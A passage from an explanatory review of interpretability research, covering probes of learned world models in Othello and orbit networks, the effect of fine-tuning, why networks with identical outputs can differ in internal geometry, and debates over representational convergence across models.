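where $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on data set $D$. The researchers compared this with the same measure for a model that received the true state. For orbits, the two agreed poorly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

When the number of states is limited, the probe gives two scores. The first rises when inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and the second rises when inputs with different states get different predictions. Each is 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model.

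In Othello, the state is the board. All five kinds of network that Vafa and colleagues trained chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. The table compares them with networks that had no training on Othello before fine-tuning. The last column gives each network's accuracy after fine-tuning on a separate task, judging whether black or white has more discs.

| Network | Same board, same prediction: untrained → trained | Different board, different prediction: untrained → trained | Who has more discs: untrained → trained |
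|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |

Training on Othello greatly improved the transformer's ability to learn which player has more discs, a property of the whole board, but it did not improve the probe's scores. So the network had learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

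Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores also do better on tasks like this one. They combine the two probe scores into a ratio and report only the absolute value of its correlation with accuracy, which reaches 0.96 for a task about the edge squares. When recalculated from their tables, the correlations have the same absolute values but are negative, so networks with higher ratios were less accurate. A single untrained RNN with an extreme ratio accounts for much of the negative correlation. The published results therefore do not support the claim that the probe predicts how well a network will learn new tasks.

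Their evidence that the networks tend to confuse different boards with the same legal next moves is more convincing. In all five kinds of network, the fine-tuned copies were more likely to give two different boards the same prediction if the boards allowed the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

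The belief-state experiments suggest a possible explanation, since the last layer there lost distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next symbol. If the fine-tuned output reads from the last layer, boards with the same legal moves may have similar representations there even though earlier layers still separate them. With only 100 examples, fine-tuning might not recover the difference. This would also explain how linear probes can find the board in a network that does badly on the inductive-bias probe.

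### Whether fine-tuning tests the original model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a fine-tuned copy might fail because the new training destroyed what the original had learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that this happened with the orbits. They repeated the experiment but, instead of fine-tuning the model, fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe decoded the force with a correlation above 0.90, even for kinds of solar system outside the training data. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05.

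They also compared the activations before and after fine-tuning. The deeper layers had changed a lot. The model now relied on quantities that stay constant along an orbit, such as mass, and discarded speed and distance, which vary. This fits the strange formulas that Vafa and colleagues found, three of which contain a mass but no distance.

Fine-tuning does not always do this kind of damage. In two of the three fluid simulations that Internò and colleagues studied, a fully fine-tuned network estimated internal energy nearly as well as a probe on the unchanged network, with average errors of 41% against 37% for a turbulent gas and 21% against 18% for a giant star. In the third, a supernova, the original network predicted the simulation badly and the probe failed too, but fine-tuning gave fairly accurate results. Judging the original network by those results would have overstated what it had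 learned.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The probe shows that the force can be recovered from the unchanged model, but not that the model used it. Vafa and colleagues ask which description a model relies on when it has to learn something new. That matters to anyone who plans to adapt the model, but it is a different question from what the original model computes.

An earlier 2024 study by Vafa and other colleagues avoids the problem because it did not fine-tune the models it tested. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models nearly always chose legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes contained many streets that do not exist, and they handled detours badly. These failures are in the models' own outputs, so they are stronger evidence against a coherent map than a failure after fine-tuning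 would be.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit model did not learn Newton's law and attribute this to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary token, so the model had to learn which bins are next to each other. In the released model, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe predicted a bin's position from its starting vector with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. That corresponds to a typical error of about 11 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) for coordinates between −50 and 50 AU.

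They argue that a model with such a poor map cannot calculate distances, let alone forces. But the model predicts positions almost perfectly, so it could store them accurately in a nonlinear form, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, or work them out in later layers. The second possibility would fit the success of Internò and colleagues, who probed activations inside the network rather than the starting vectors.

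Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the network could see and used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

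With two positions, a network has little choice but to calculate something like the force. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_i}{\lVert\vec r_i\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, and these networks made more accurate predictions because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Next-position prediction therefore gave them no reason to prefer Newton's description.

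The two-position result depends on every star in these simulations having the same mass, so that a planet's position alone determined the gravitational pull. In the data from Vafa and colleagues, the mass varied tenfold from star to star, and two positions would not have been enough to determine it.

Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes alone. To test whether the network uses the gravitational force, they could change the activations to represent a planet twice as far from its star and check whether the gravitational term in the next prediction falls to a quarter of its original value.

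## Networks with the same outputs and different internal geometry

Two networks can both predict orbits well even though a probe recovers the force more accurately from one and the ellipse more accurately from the other. Those networks received different numbers of past positions, and their predictions differed slightly. But networks with identical outputs can also arrange their activations differently, which limits what we can infer about behaviour from a shape in activation space.

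The simplest case is a two-layer linear network. It multiplies an input by a matrix $W_1$ to get hidden activations, then multiplies these by a matrix $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1).$$

Replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ moves the hidden activations, and replacing $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ cancels the effect on the output.

Suppose that a network gives each item two scores, one for animal (1) or plant (−1) and one for large (1) or small (−1). Let $A$ halve the first hidden coordinate and double the second:

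| Item | Hidden activation, wide network | Hidden activation, tall network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Horse | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Daisy | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |
| Oak | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) |

In the wide network, the mouse is 2 units from the horse and 4 from the daisy. In the tall network, these distances are swapped. Someone comparing nearest neighbours would conclude that the wide network sorts items into animals and plants and the tall one sorts them by size, although the outputs treat the two distinctions alike. Representational similarity analysis on these distances gives a correlation of −0.16 between the two networks, even though they produce the same outputs.

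The hidden geometry does not determine the outputs either, since one could keep $W_1$ and replace $W_2$ with something else.

### When the task determines the geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every set of weights that minimises the squared error of a two-layer linear network with a wide enough hidden layer. Many of these solutions allow almost any hidden geometry. For a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct.

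They then asked which further requirements would tie the geometry to the task. Here $X$ holds the training inputs:

| Weights | Does the training data fix the similarities between hidden activations? | What favours these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any that minimise the error | No | Accuracy on the training data |
| Those that also minimise $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | No | Noise in the inputs |
| Those that also minimise $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Yes | Noise in the weights |
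| Those that also minimise $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Yes | A preference for small weights |

Changing the hidden geometry with $A$ leaves the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged, so it doesn't affect the network's robustness to input noise or its accuracy on new data. It can affect robustness to noise in the weights, because errors in $W_2$ do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in $W_1$ do more damage when $W_2$ is large.

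For the four items, the sum $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ is 21.25 in both the wide and the tall network. The lowest possible value is 8, which requires the items to form a square, at any angle, with corners one unit from the centre. The mouse is then equally far from the horse and the daisy, as in the outputs. More generally, solutions with the lowest sum preserve the distinctions in the outputs but make their variances less unequal, so a distinction with nine times the output variance of another has only three times its hidden variance.

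Minimising the size of the weights gives a geometry that reflects the statistics of the inputs as well as the task. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different geometries, even when both geometries are task-specific.

Braun and colleagues simulated networks that drifted among equally good solutions and compared their hidden activations. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the activations at the start of the drift soon failed, although the outputs had not changed.

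Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs from different internal activations. Duplicating a ReLU unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves every output unchanged, as does adding a unit with no outgoing weights. The researchers took a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits and changed its weights until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

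These constructions show what is possible, not what training usually produces. The digit network's geometry reflected the task before the researchers altered it, as is often the case for networks trained from small initial weights. Weight decay should also favour such a geometry, because it keeps the weights small. The geometry of an ordinarily trained network is therefore less arbitrary than the algebra allows, but matching outputs alone don't establish this.

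### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture but were produced in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so its picture shows its output for every possible input.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated the networks that drew them to produce the next generation, occasionally adding units and connections. Visitors usually followed whatever looked interesting instead of aiming for a particular picture. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered form. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same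 layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures were effectively identical.

Each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture by colouring every pixel according to the unit's activation there. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units showed a patchwork of irregular patterns, with no sign of the symmetry before the output layer.

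The researchers then swept individual weights, gradually changing one at a time and redrawing the picture at each step. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate computations draw the two sides of the skull when one could draw both, and entangled because features that should vary independently change together.

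When principal components were examined and the weights were changed in random directions, the trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. These tests checked whether the trained network might look just as orderly along axes other than individual units, which are only one choice of coordinates.

The weight sweeps also favour the evolved network because people selected its ancestors when they liked the results of mutation, and a weight sweep is much like a mutation. Gradient descent trained the other network only to reproduce the finished picture. The comparison is good evidence that networks with identical outputs can respond very differently to changes in their weights, but weaker evidence of a general defect in gradient descent.

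The extension to large models is more speculative. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed in all three attempts with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 handled every kind of object correctly. They suggest that a larger model may unify its separate procedures or may have enough of them to cover the usual cases. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these possibilities. A network trained on one skull is also much less likely to learn symmetry than one trained on many, and the researchers leave the experiment with several skulls to future work.

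Studies of the internals of trained networks give mixed evidence on whether their knowledge is fractured. The many local rules in the Othello model resemble fracture, whereas Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays and ordinary sums. A large model's knowledge may therefore be fractured for some skills and not for others.

### Why a large pattern need not be an important one

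Ordinary training can also make the geometry misleading within a single network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

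*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, even though each had its own output and mattered equally to the task. A tenfold difference in variance means that the two values of the hard feature were only about a third as far apart as those of the easy one. The output layer can compensate with larger weights, just as $W_2A^{-1}$ compensates for $A$.

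Although the network computed both features, the first two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Beating chance on the hard feature required at least four components. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

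The hard feature's signal affected the network's answers even though it was small. Shifting the activations along that feature's direction reversed the answers about it without affecting those about the easy feature. The shift needed was smaller than for the easy feature.

Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. Training a network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The rest arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over different intermediate patterns. When the researchers counted all the patterns in the four relevant digits, the imbalance disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones, and in transformers, features reported earlier in the output took up more variance than those reported later.

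The direction of the bias varies. Some image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Certain combinations of optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. So we cannot correct for the bias simply by assuming that weak signals matter more.

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network trained on easy ones. Cosine similarity gave much the same results as straight-line distance.

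Interventions do not completely solve this, because researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to decide where to intervene. Researchers can therefore confirm that a prominent feature matters and still miss a fainter one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend accounting for all of a system's behaviour, because any behaviour left unexplained shows that the analysis has missed something. In their toy networks, for example, the easy feature could not account for half of the answers.

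An extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every step is systematic, but the encryption prevents any simple probe from reading the numbers. Computing this way is also too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason that learned systems have more readable representations.

### What the outputs do determine

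A network's outputs place some limits on its internal geometry. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder et al., 2020) showed that for a large family of models, the outputs determine the learned representation up to a linear transformation. The result strictly applies only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, but in the paper's experiments, representations came closer to satisfying it as models and data sets grew.

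The reason is easiest to see in a model that scores each possible output $y$ by the inner product of a final activation $f(x)$ and an output vector $g(y)$. Its probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big),$$

where $y_0$ is any fixed output. If two such models always give the same probabilities, these inner products must match for every $y$. When the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ point in enough directions to span the activation space, the matching products determine one model's activation as a fixed linear function of the other's.

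Invertible linear transformations preserve loops, order and constant displacements but can change distances, so a claim that the weekdays form a loop is safer than a claim that they are evenly spaced. If two models' representations differ only by such a transformation, any linear probe that works on one has a counterpart that works equally well on the other.

This guarantee covers only the activations just before the output. Earlier layers can differ in more complicated ways, as in the clock and pizza networks. The guarantee also requires the probabilities to match exactly. When one of two outputs leads by 10 logits, its probability is 99.995%, and doubling the lead to 20 raises it by less than 0.005 percentage points. Two confident models can therefore have nearly identical probabilities but noticeably different final activations.

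Another response is to define distance differently. For networks that generate data, *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) measures a hidden path by the length of the path it produces in the outputs, using the pullback metric that Wurgaft and colleagues applied to steering. Measured in the outputs, the mouse is 2 units from both the horse and the daisy in both the wide and tall networks. *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry* (2022) makes a similar point about separate training runs, where the hidden shapes differ but the shortest paths between the same points should have the same length.

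For classifiers, it is less obvious how to measure distance between outputs. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) considers the Fisher information metric, which measures how quickly the output probabilities change. This metric works poorly when a classifier maps each class to nearly a single point, so the paper instead proposes measuring distance with an extra output layer trained for the purpose.

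Pullback distances are stable because they depend on the outputs, but this also limits what they can explain. Two networks with the same outputs will have the same pullback distances even if they use different algorithms. The distances match only for activations that real inputs produce, and the networks may respond quite differently when an intervention creates other activations.

### Whether trained networks converge anyway

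Training might still lead different networks to similar internal geometry, even if their outputs don't determine it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They proposed that this happens despite differences in architecture and training data, and even between image and text models. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, they tested the hypothesis by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

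*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) identifies two reasons why such scores can rise with model size even if the models are not converging. The first is that scores can rise with width even when the activations are unrelated. For 1,000 inputs and activations made of independent random numbers, centred kernel alignment is about 0.09 when both networks have 100 units and 0.80 when both have 4,000. The second is that researchers often report the best match between any two layers, which is likely to be higher by chance when there are more pairs to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

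To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to measure the scores expected by chance. After the correction, most of the growth in centred kernel alignment disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which items were nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the models did not show the same agreement about the distances to those neighbours.

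*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes the negative half of this result. It shows that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can itself remove the growth in centred kernel alignment, so wider convergence remains an open question.

The outputs alone do not require the surviving agreement about neighbours, so something about the data or the training process must favour similar arrangements, as word statistics do for the months. But the agreement may cover only part of what the models compute. Lampinen and colleagues point out that networks could converge on the easiest features, which dominate similarity scores, while representing the harder ones differently.

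### Training the geometry directly

Todd and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its internal representations closer to ideal circles and helices. The model's answers improved, but copying the improved shapes back into the original model barely helped.

For the months of the year, copying the improved circles did no better than copying a random subspace of the same size. But copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most recovered most of the improvement.

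Ordinary training on the correct months also sharpened the decimal circles. The fit to an ideal circle rose by an average of 0.23 for the periods that suit decimal numbers and by about 0.04 for the others. Both kinds of training sharpened the circles and improved the answers, but most of the change that improved the answers was outside the circles' planes.
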